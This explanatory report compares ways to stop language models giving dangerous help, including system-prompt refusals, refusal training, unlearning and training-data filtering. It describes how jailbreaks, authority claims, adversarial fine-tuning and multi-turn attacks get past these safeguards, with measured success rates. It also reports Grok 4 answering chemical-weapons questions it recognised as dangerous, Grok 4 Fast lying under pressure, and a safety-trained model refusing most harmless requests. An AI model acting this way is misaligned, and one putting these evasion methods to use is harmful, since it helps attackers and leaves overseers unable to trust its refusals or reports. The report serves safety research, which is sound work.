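# Filtering training data versus instructing language models to refuse: which better prevents dangerous help

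## What are the ways to stop a language model from giving dangerous help?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them on enormous collections of text, from which they learn a good deal of science and engineering. Some of that knowledge could help a person build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, found that several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

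A developer can use four main measures, alone or in combination, to stop a model from giving dangerous help. It can put an instruction to refuse in the text that precedes every conversation. It can train the model to refuse. It can try to remove the dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Or it can delete hazardous text from the training data, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. The measures differ mostly in who can undo them and how hard that is, because of how developers build and run a model.

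### From text to model

A model is a network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units, and a large model has billions of them. Whatever the model has learned is spread across the weights, with no separate store of facts that a developer could open and edit.

Most of the learning happens in pretraining. The developer assembles a corpus, largely from the internet, and runs the model over it passage by passage. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct token shrinks. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Knowing some virology makes it easier to predict the next word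 of a virology paper, so a model that trains on enough virology papers learns some virology, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has little tendency to answer questions. In post-training, developers teach it to answer them by training it further on examples of good answers, or by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights toward the ones they prefer. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers and anyone else who has the weights can do it. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on its radiology records. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker might, is called adversarial fine-tuning.

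Once a model is in service, its weights normally stay fixed and only the input text varies. Part of that text is the system prompt, which contains instructions for the model's behavior that the developer or the business running the service places before the user's messages. A shop might use it to limit the model to answering questions about the shop's products.

### One expression, four measures

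All of this fits into one line:

$$p(y \mid s, u;\ \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathrm{Post}(\mathrm{Pre}(D))$$

The model gives a probability $p$ to each possible answer $y$, given the system prompt $s$ and the user's message $u$. Its weights $\theta$ come from pretraining on the corpus $D$, followed by post-training. The four measures differ in which of these things they change, or in how they change it.

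A prompted refusal changes $s$ by adding a sentence that tells the model to decline certain requests. This takes little effort and works immediately, but only to the extent that post-training has taught the model to follow system prompts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for model behavior, describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions outrank those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions outrank users'. The model has to learn this ranking in training.

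In post-training, the developer can adjust the model's weights $\theta$ by training it to refuse dangerous requests, often including requests that use known jailbreaks. The model has already learned the dangerous knowledge in pretraining, and refusal training leaves that knowledge in the weights.

Unlearning also changes $\theta$, but it aims to make the model perform poorly on a forget domain, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, without changing its performance on a retain domain, such as the rest of biology. Unlearning algorithms usually balance one penalty for remaining knowledge of the forget domain against another for lost knowledge of the retain domain.

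Pretraining data filtering changes the training data $D$. The developer scores the corpus for hazardous content, removes the documents or individual tokens that score too high, and pretrains on the rest. The developer must choose the filter before pretraining, which is expensive, and may have to pretrain again if the filter turns out to be poor.

Some methods fall under more than one heading. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a kind of unlearning during pretraining. They removed medical documents from the corpus, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

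Companies that run their own models also place safeguards around them, such as programs that screen questions and answers, or staff who close abusive accounts. These safeguards can be very useful, but only while the company runs the model.

### Who controls what

People reach a model by different routes, and each route puts different parts of the expression in their hands.

| Who | User message $u$ | System prompt $s$ | Weights $\theta$ | Original corpus $D$ |
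|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Yes | No | No | No |
| API customer, who sends requests from their own software | Yes | Often | No | No |
| API customer with fine-tuning access | Yes | Often | Partly, by training on data the developer accepts | No |
| Holder of open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A safeguard is therefore weak against anyone who controls the thing it depends on. An API customer who writes the system prompt can leave out the instruction to refuse. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do the same, and can also switch off any screening program that came with it and fine-tune the refusals away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that several research teams have shown models to be vulnerable to tampering through fine-tuning APIs as well, so the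 middle row of the table is less safe than it looks. The row for open weights would also apply to anyone who stole a closed model's weights.

A chat user controls only the message $u$, but the model's answer depends on $u$ as well as on the weights. A model trained to refuse has to detect that a message is dangerous, so the user can keep rewording the message until the model fails to detect the danger. People call a message that succeeds a jailbreak.

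Attackers can also get around filtering by adding the missing knowledge after pretraining. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model on a second corpus, an objection to filtering that *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) raised, and any user can paste a document into the message. Outsiders can't restore what a developer removed from the pretraining data, and repeating the pretraining of a leading model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Filtering therefore requires an attacker to supply the dangerous knowledge instead of unlocking what the model already knows.

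### Suppressed and absent knowledge

A language model can fail to help with a dangerous question because it refuses to share what it knows or because it never learned about the subject. The two kinds of model may look equally safe in an ordinary test, but an attacker would have to get past the refusal in the first and supply the missing knowledge to the second.

Fine-tuning tends to suppress a model's abilities rather than remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the main experimental study of filtering against biological risk, opens by quoting Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically lays a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified." A little more fine-tuning restores the original abilities. EleutherAI's accompanying post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, adds that a model that lacks information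 on how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomber even if it never refuses.

Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text can show whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or has that knowledge but is prevented from using it. Encyclopedia articles about other subjects cannot teach a model virology, so if its knowledge of virology returns after training on them, that knowledge was in the weights all along. When O'Brien and colleagues tried this, knowledge returned in models with a post-training safeguard that scrambles the processing of hazardous text, but not in models trained on filtered data.

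Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but it seems mostly to suppress it. Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Li and colleagues applied linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity, to models that had been through their unlearning method. The probes recovered the missing answers at barely better than chance. But a linear probe can find only information that is encoded in a simple form. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites several later studies in which a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning defeated unlearning, which suggests that the knowledge was still there.

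Filtering reduces what a model knows about a dangerous subject but doesn't eliminate it. The filter misses some documents, and permitted text on related subjects covers some of the same material.

### Measuring how well a safeguard holds

For refusals the usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain an answer the safeguard should have prevented. It means little without the number of tries. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and attempts are independent, then at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

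$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If attackers succeed half the time when given ten independent attempts, their chance of success on each attempt, $q$, is about 7 percent. A report could therefore list the same safeguard's failure rate as 7 percent or 50 percent. Real attackers do better than independent guessing because they learn from their failures. The rate also depends on what the judges count as success. A model that complies with a request but gives wrong or empty instructions has failed to refuse, yet it may have given no dangerous help, so counting compliance is a poor way to grade filtering.

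Tamper resistance is how much fine-tuning or other alteration of the model a safeguard can survive. Researchers at EleutherAI distinguish it from tamper robustness, which means withstanding any amount of fine-tuning on good data, and they do not expect filtering to achieve that. Casper and colleagues go further and hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can at best make removing them onerous. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring tamper resistance; some studies count training steps, and others count tokens, compute or effort. A badly tuned attack also makes any defense look good.

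Recovery cost turns the idea into a quantity: the data, compute or money it takes to bring a safeguarded model up to the performance of one without the safeguard. Glarou and Jaggi measured it in tokens. In symbols, with $L_F$ for the loss on text from the forget domain, $\theta^{(n)}$ for the safeguarded model after fine-tuning on $n$ tokens of such text, and $\bar\theta$ for a model pretrained on the unfiltered corpus, the cost is

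$$C = \min\{\,n : L_F(\theta^{(n)}) \le L_F(\bar\theta)\,\}$$

The attack settings for each model were the ones that reached the threshold with the fewest tokens. This is the right choice because an attacker would also tune the attack.

Published multiples of this kind can measure different things. With models of about one billion weights, Glarou and Jaggi's method raised the number of tokens needed for recovery twentyfold over filtering alone, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million. Pretraining had used roughly 20 billion. Rathi and Radford's best-known figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown from filtering single tokens, compares pretraining runs. An unfiltered model needs only a seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model does. This shows how far behind the filtered model is, but not how much further training it would need to catch up.

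### Why researchers test harmless stand-ins

Those experiments use medical text because almost nobody tests these safeguards in public on real weapons knowledge. A published exam on the subject would help attackers. Researchers instead use proxy knowledge, less dangerous material that stands in for the hazardous kind, so they can release their questions and results for others to check. Rathi and Radford also needed a proxy because the models they could afford to train were too small to show any dangerous capability. They made medicine the forget domain and biology the closest part of the retain domain.

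The most widely used proxy is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues built for more than $200,000. Specialists wrote multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of something hazardous, and other experts then removed anything too sensitive to publish. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports that the current version has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, covers topics such as virology, the history of biological weapons and the viral vectors that doctors use in gene therapy. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25 percent.

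Li and colleagues tested whether their public biology questions were a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge by comparing them with 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but the test covers one unlearning method and one style of question, and it measures only knowledge. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model with a low score probably lacks what it would need to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together into a working plan. Medicine has not been checked as a proxy in a comparable way. It is also a vast field, and Casper and colleagues judge from the studies so far that filtering works for whole scientific domains but not for niche topics, so results from medicine may overstate how well a filter would work on something narrower.

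A worse flaw in WMDP-Bio is that a model can evidently do well on it while knowing rather little biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. When they gave three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50 and 55 percent.

O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. The Robust version drops the 405 questions that all three models got right without seeing the question, leaving 868. The Verified Cloze version never shows the options together. Instead, it measures the probability the model gives each answer separately, corrects for length, and counts the likeliest answer as the model's choice. It drops 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, leaving 1,076. Their unfiltered model scored 53 percent on the full set and 43 percent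 on the Robust version.

The Robust version may overcorrect by discarding questions that test real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, found that models often answer correctly without seeing the question because they infer it from the options, which shouldn't count as a shortcut. On one benchmark, the share of questions with apparent shortcuts fell from 83 to 6 percent after the audit set such cases aside. O'Brien and colleagues' scores also suggest that the discarded questions tested some biology. The unfiltered model got 73 percent of the 405 discarded questions right, and their most heavily filtered model got 49 percent. If those questions tested only exam tricks, the two models should have scored alike. The gap is much smaller on the remaining 868 questions, at 43 percent against 35, so the Robust version probably understates how much biology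 knowledge the filter removed.

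## How well does a refusal written into the system prompt hold?

An instruction to refuse in the system prompt is a few sentences of ordinary text. Special markers usually separate it from the user's message, but the model processes both as one sequence, and no separate program checks that the answer obeys the prompt. The instruction can only change how likely each answer is.

For a dangerous message $u$, let $R$ be the answers that refuse and $H$ the answers that help. If $s$ is a system prompt with the instruction to refuse, and $s_0$ is the same prompt without it, then the effect of the instruction is a change in the log odds of refusal:

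$$\Delta(u)=\log\frac{p(R\mid s,u;\theta)}{p(H\mid s,u;\theta)}-\log\frac{p(R\mid s_0,u;\theta)}{p(H\mid s_0,u;\theta)}$$

A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so no instruction to refuse can rule out a helpful answer. Suppose a model would help half the time without the instruction, and the instruction multiplies the odds of refusal by 100. The model then helps about once in 101 attempts. A user who sends the same message 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting help at least once.

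The effect also depends on $u$, which the user chooses. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can look for wording that makes $\Delta$ small, for instance by claiming the rule doesn't apply to them. The model then has two conflicting instructions and needs a way to rank them.

Researchers call such a ranking an instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, gave it an exact form. Start with the set $B_0$ of all possible answers and go through the sources of instructions from the highest rank to the lowest. If $C_i$ is the set of answers that source $i$ allows, then

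$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some answer is in both sets}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, a system prompt that forbids help with weapons removes all such answers from the set, and no later message can put them back. Real models only approximate the rule. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody programs a language model to put the system prompt first. It learns to do so from training examples, so it can make mistakes and users can manipulate it. Administrator rights on a computer, which people often compare to the system prompt, are different because the operating system enforces them by blocking ordinary users from protected files.

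### How often the system prompt wins

To test whether models rank the system prompt above the user's message, researchers put a rule in the system prompt and a contrary request in the user's message. They mostly use harmless rules, such as answering in French, because a program can check whether the model obeyed.

To test more realistic rules, Mu and colleagues took system prompts from two public collections of custom chatbots, OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. The prompts averaged about five checkable rules each. The researchers adapted 14 of them and wrote 239 user messages by hand, some compatible with the rules and some in conflict with them. In another 504 tests, they tried to distract the model by filling the conversation with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. Distraction worked better when the examples took the form of earlier turns in the conversation,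 and as their number rose from 5 to 20. A model can therefore become less reliable at following a rule at the top of a long conversation, even if nobody argues with the rule.

A model may also fail because it has too many rules to follow. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules of the form "if this happens, print that." The user's messages didn't conflict with the rules or try to trick the model. All five models did reasonably well with a few rules, but their pass rates fell toward zero as the number of rules grew. A developer who adds a refusal policy to an already long system prompt can't assume the model will apply it as reliably as if it were the only instruction.

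System prompts held less well when the user's message directly contradicted them. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible formatting rules, such as all capitals against all lowercase. It tested each pair twice, with a different rule in the system prompt each time, for a total of 1,200 test cases. The six models, all from 2024, followed a single rule 75 to 91 percent of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the user's message contradicted the system prompt, they followed the system prompt 10 to 46 percent of the time on average. Larger models were not reliably better, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini. The failures include answers that followed neither rule, so the models followed the user's rule somewhat less often than these figures suggest.

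Geng and colleagues then put both rules in the user's message and attributed them to people of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern. All three models they tried this on followed the more authoritative source more often than they had followed the system prompt. Presenting a rule as the view of most experts had the strongest effect, raising obedience from 43 to 62 percent in GPT-4o mini and from 10 to 47 percent in a small Qwen model from Alibaba. Models presumably learn to defer to experts and bosses from a huge amount of ordinary text in pretraining, and to the system prompt from far fewer examples afterward. Anyone can write a message that sounds authoritative, so an attacker could exploit this.

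A low score could also mean that a model tends not to follow a particular rule wherever it appears. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules about language, format, style and content. For each pair, they measured how often the model followed the rule in the system prompt over the one in the user's message. They then put both rules in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first. The difference between the two rates measures the effect of putting the rule in the system prompt.

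The models fell into three groups. In the first, moving a rule into the system prompt made the models more likely to follow it, by 45 percentage points for Google's Gemma-4-31B and about 20 for two others. In the second group, of two models, it made almost no difference. In the third, two Llama models from Meta and a Qwen model became 15 to 29 points *less* likely to follow the rule. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, followed the system prompt in 10 percent of conflicts, although every model followed either rule at least 94 percent of the time when given that rule alone. When the user's message imitated a jailbreak, the rate at which the two Llama models followed the system prompt fell to 2 percent or less, while the first group showed no comparable drop.

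One likely reason for the negative effect is that the user's message comes last. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed, varied only where they appeared and how the software labeled them, and scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the first line won 72 to 95 percent of the time. When they were in separate messages, the first won only 23 to 63 percent of the time. A policy at the start of the system prompt lost most of its conflicts with later messages in every Qwen model. OpenAI had trained its gpt-oss models on an explicit instruction hierarchy, and in those models the policy won most of its conflicts when it had an effect at all.

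In tasks that involved using tools or writing files, Laddha and colleagues found that every model followed a policy less often when it was in the system prompt than when the same text appeared at the start of the conversation as a labeled user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 points. The system role therefore seems to give no protection of its own in these tasks, even in the models that OpenAI trained to respect it.

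Newer and larger models follow the system prompt more reliably. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system prompt and user. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6 percent of the time. GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1 percent and Grok 4.20 in 92.7 percent, but the open-weight Qwen 3 235B did so in only 60.4 percent. Rules about permitted topics and opinions, which are the closest to a refusal policy, held in 93.8 percent of cases, while a ban on using any tools held in only 53.2 percent.

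The wording of the rule also affects how well models follow it. McCauley and colleagues compared a plainly stated rule with a version that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Average compliance with the rule rose from 78.3 to 93.2 percent, and in Qwen 3 235B it rose from 33.1 to 70.6 percent. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal, and the average fell back to 85.0 percent. To pass this version, a model had to both keep the rule and refuse in the required way, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

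It's unclear how far any of this applies to requests for help with weapons, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave the question open for their own results. A user's request for lowercase letters is reasonable, and a model has no reason to refuse it apart from the system prompt. With a weapons request, refusal training usually reinforces the system prompt, so formatting tests may understate how well a prompted refusal holds. But the users in these tests mostly made one simple request and gave up, while a person who wants a weapon would try again.

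### Training the hierarchy

If models learn to rank system prompts above user messages in training, developers can improve that training. Mu and colleagues generated about 18,500 user messages for 1,850 real system prompts, and roughly half of the messages conflicted with the prompt. They trained models first on good answers and then on pairs of good and bad answers. The second step helped most. After both steps, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored higher than GPT-4o mini on all their tests of following system prompts, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini on an instruction hierarchy. They still concluded that no current technique makes system prompts reliable.

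*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train models to reason about how the system prompt and the user's request relate before they answer. Its training set pairs rules in the system prompt with user requests, some compatible and some rewritten to conflict. A program checks each answer, and the model receives a reward when the answer is correct.

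Guo and colleagues also used rewards that a program could check, but instead of fixed conflicts they used an attacker, a second language model without safeguards that repeatedly sent messages to the model in training and revised them based on the results. They kept the rules simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure would show that the model had ranked the instructions wrongly rather than that the task was too hard. Some examples contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing these counted as a failure. Without these examples, the model learned to refuse too much.

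The result carried over to real safety policies. Guo and colleagues put such policies in the system prompts of the original GPT-5-Mini and the version with the new training, then tested both on difficult conversations about prohibited subjects. The new training reduced unsafe behavior from 6.6 to 0.7 percent, with little loss of helpfulness. This is probably the best evidence that hierarchy training on trivial rules makes prompted refusals stronger. It doesn't show how well a prompt would work alone, because GPT-5-Mini already had refusal training.

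Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models. Those who got a given model to break a given type of rule split a bounty, usually $510. The attackers could revise their messages as often as they liked.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| With hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
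| With hierarchy training and a second model checking answers | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training made attacks much less successful, but they still worked more than a tenth of the time against rules far simpler than a weapons policy. The attackers were paid remote workers with varied backgrounds, not specialists. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker model against the improved version, and its attacks kept getting more effective.

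### The case of Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put a refusal policy in the system prompt of a model that many people had already found too willing to help. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. As Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted a week later, the release came without the safety report that is standard in the industry.

The forum post *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) describes one person's tests of Grok 4 on July 10 and 11. The model gave detailed answers about chemical weapons and other dangerous subjects when the tester did little more than claim an educational purpose. Summaries of its reasoning often noted that a request was dangerous or illegal, and it answered anyway. By July 15, xAI had added what looked like keyword filters for some subjects, but they did not stop the tester's methods. The tester reported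 no success rate and did not check whether the answers would have worked. Still, the account suggests that Grok 4 could already identify dangerous requests and lacked only a strong enough tendency to refuse them, which an instruction can supply quickly.

By August 20, 2025, xAI had put a basic refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt, according to its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The company reported that the policy "greatly reduces" the rate of harmful answers and that the model visibly reasoned about the policy before refusing. The model had also received some safety training, and separate filters blocked requests about biological and chemical weapons. For cyberattacks, xAI judged the refusal policy to be enough.

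xAI later moved more of the work into training. For the cheaper Grok 4 Fast, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists training on examples of correct refusals as well as a fixed safety prompt at the start of every conversation. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company describes similar training and a new input filter, and it tested the model with the system prompt it used in its products. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes training the model on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, followed by practice on harmless and harmful requests. It does not list a safety prompt among the measures.

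The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. The last column comes from AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks that a model carries out with tools, run here without jailbreaks.

| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak in user's message | Jailbreak in system prompt | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (API) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
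| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 7 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that it had mistakenly run the earlier tests only in English, although the set also included Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. The first two rows are therefore not comparable with the third, and the rise to 7 percent doesn't show that Grok 4.1 was worse. Jailbreaks seem to help the model refuse in the third row because xAI counted only requests that the model would have refused without the jailbreak. The jailbreaks were ready-made templates, so none of these columns shows what a patient person could achieve by adapting to the model's replies.

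xAI's own description suggests that the prompt made a large difference, but nobody outside the company can say how large, because xAI gave no answer rates for Grok 4 without it. Comparing the complaint in July with the near-zero rates in August doesn't isolate the prompt's effect, because the tests were different and xAI had added filters in between. It may also have changed the model's training.

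Grok 4.20 is more informative about training. It answered almost none of the harmful chat requests, apparently without a safety prompt, so a model can score well on this test without one. A prompt may still help with harmful tasks that involve tools, since xAI reported that its safety prompt made Grok 4 less willing to do them, and Grok 4.20 has the worst AgentHarm score. But these models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

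xAI published separate figures for its input filter with Grok 4.1. The filter missed 3 percent of requests for restricted biology and none for restricted chemistry. When the requests contained an attack designed to get past the filter, it missed 20 percent for biology and 12 percent for chemistry.

The cards contain one measurement of a prompt's effect with everything else fixed, though it concerns lying. On a test that pressures models to state things they don't believe, Grok 4 Fast was dishonest 47 percent of the time. Adding a few sentences telling it to be truthful lowered the rate to 21 percent. When xAI switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the same sentences lowered the rate only from 63 to 54 percent. An instruction may work better when the model can reason about it first. The refusal tests show no such gap, but the model scored almost perfectly on them both with and without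 reasoning.

Training that makes a model follow a developer's refusal policy can also make it follow a hostile customer's instructions. In xAI's automated tests with system prompts that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied 32 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4 and 20 percent for Grok 4.1. xAI called the higher rate a side effect of better instruction following.

A company can limit this problem as long as it runs the model itself. API customers of Grok 4 Fast can write their own system prompts, but xAI's software adds their text after a fixed safety prompt that they can't remove. Laddha and colleagues' results suggest this is the right order. In their tests, which didn't include Grok, models given two conflicting lines in the system message followed the second only 11 to 36 percent of the time.

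### When a prompt is enough

System prompts can work well against users who simply ask for something harmful. In a small experiment for a Harvard course on AI alignment, a student compared two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, each with about eight billion weights, one with little safety training and the other with a good deal. The student tested each model without a system prompt and with seven different ones, which used a short request to be harmless, a list of principles, and a list of detailed rules, alone and in combination.

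Every prompt made the first model refuse far more toxic requests, and suitable prompts brought its refusal rate on them within 5 percent of the safety-trained model's. The prompted model wrongly refused about half as many harmless requests as the safety-trained model when the requests were chosen to look especially suspicious, and between a tenth and a fifth as many when they were milder. The safety-trained model refused at least 98 percent of the suspicious-looking but harmless requests, which would make it useless for many legitimate purposes. Prompting looks like a better choice than this model's safety training.

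The comparison has weaknesses. The student could not find two models that differed only in safety training, so the comparison used one built on a Qwen base model and one built on a Llama base model. Each test used a few hundred questions and ran three times, and the rate of wrongful refusals varied widely. The safety training may also have been unusually clumsy. In three commercial models, the prompts increased both warranted and wrongful refusals, and the best wording differed from one model to another.

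Most importantly, nobody in the experiment tried to get around the prompt. Mu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did poorly at following its system prompt, and its published format puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation without a separate marker. A model can therefore follow an instruction quite well when nobody opposes it, yet stop following it when the user objects. A refusal written into the system prompt may still be good enough for a company that mostly wants to stop casual misuse and to change its policy without retraining.

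### When someone else runs the model

A prompted refusal gives no protection against a person who has the weights, because they can delete it. The model then answers according to $s_0$ again, with $\Delta$ gone, and recovery takes zero tokens. Hierarchy training doesn't help, because it teaches the model to obey the system prompt, and the new owner can put a different instruction there.

Without the system prompt's instruction to refuse, a model still has any refusal training it received and everything it learned in pretraining. When xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards to measure its abilities, the model scored 60 percent on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Human experts score about 22 percent.

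## How much effort does it take to talk a model out of a trained refusal?

A trained refusal works even when there is no system prompt, and a chat user can get past it only with a jailbreak. Depending on the model and the subject, a publicly known jailbreak can work within a few minutes, or an expert can need many hours to find one.

### How developers train refusals

The oldest common method uses human feedback. People compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one, which for a weapons request is the refusal. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives a score $r(u,y)$ to each answer $y$ to a message $u$. The difference between two scores should predict which answer people would prefer:

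$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(u,y_1)-r(u,y_2))}}$$

The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, models tend to find strange answers that score well and read badly. Let $p_0$ be the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. For a refusal $y_R$ and a helpful answer $y_H$, the ideal result of this training is

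$$\frac{p(y_R\mid u)}{p(y_H\mid u)}=\frac{p_0(y_R\mid u)}{p_0(y_H\mid u)}\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{r(u,y_R)-r(u,y_H)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training multiplies the odds of refusal by a factor that depends on the gap between the two scores. If the starting model was equally likely to refuse or help, the trained model helps about 0.67 percent of the time when the gap is $5\beta$ and about 27 percent of the time when it is $\beta$. Real training only approximates this formula, and the gap varies from message to message.

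Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces human ratings of harmfulness with a list of written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and the developer trains the reward model on its choices.

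OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, from 2024, is a training method for models that reason in writing before they answer. The developer gives the model a safety policy and has it reason about how the policy applies to a request. A second model grades the results. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the best results with the policy text removed from the input, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Further training rewards answers that comply with the policy.

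### Why a trained refusal can fail

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, gives the standard account of why these methods fail. It identifies two causes, mismatched generalization and competing objectives.

Mismatched generalization means that a model's abilities extend to more situations than its refusals do. Pretraining covers a huge range of languages, formats and subjects, but refusal training covers only a small part of that range. A model that learned to refuse a dangerous request in its ordinary form may therefore understand and answer the same request in an unusual form.

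Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to be helpful, to follow instructions and to refuse. The score $r$ combines credit for helping with a penalty for harm. A message that makes refusal look especially unhelpful narrows the gap between the scores for refusing and complying, even if the model has detected that the request is dangerous.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. For every request in a collection from the companies' own red-teaming, at least one attack worked. They argued that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem, because a larger model also understands requests disguised in more ways.

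Evidence suggests that greater capability alone does little to make models resist attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government tests of more than 30 leading systems, compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Differences in exam scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) recalled that people had once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers, but attributed most of the progress to deliberate investment by companies.

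### What happens when the attacker keeps talking

Many safety tests consist of one message and one graded answer. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) also tested conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. They ran about 2,000 single messages and 470 conversational attacks against each of 15 closed models. They left out the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might add, so the results mostly reflect the models' training. An attack counted as successful if Cisco's labeling process marked it as having met the attacker's objective.

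The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against six of the models.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 73 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24 | 43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34 | 88 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34 | 8 |

A model that looks safe in single-message tests can do much worse in conversation. GPT-5.4 failed nine times as often. The extra turns may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests used different attack techniques. All three of Amazon's models did better in conversation. The two rows for Grok are easier to interpret because they show the same model under the same attacks. Letting it reason before answering halved the attacks' success rate in conversation, but it still failed more than four times in ten.

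Success depended more on the model than on the conversational technique. Averaged over all the models, the least effective of five families of technique succeeded 20 percent of the time, and the most effective, which involved role-play, 30 percent. Within each family, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

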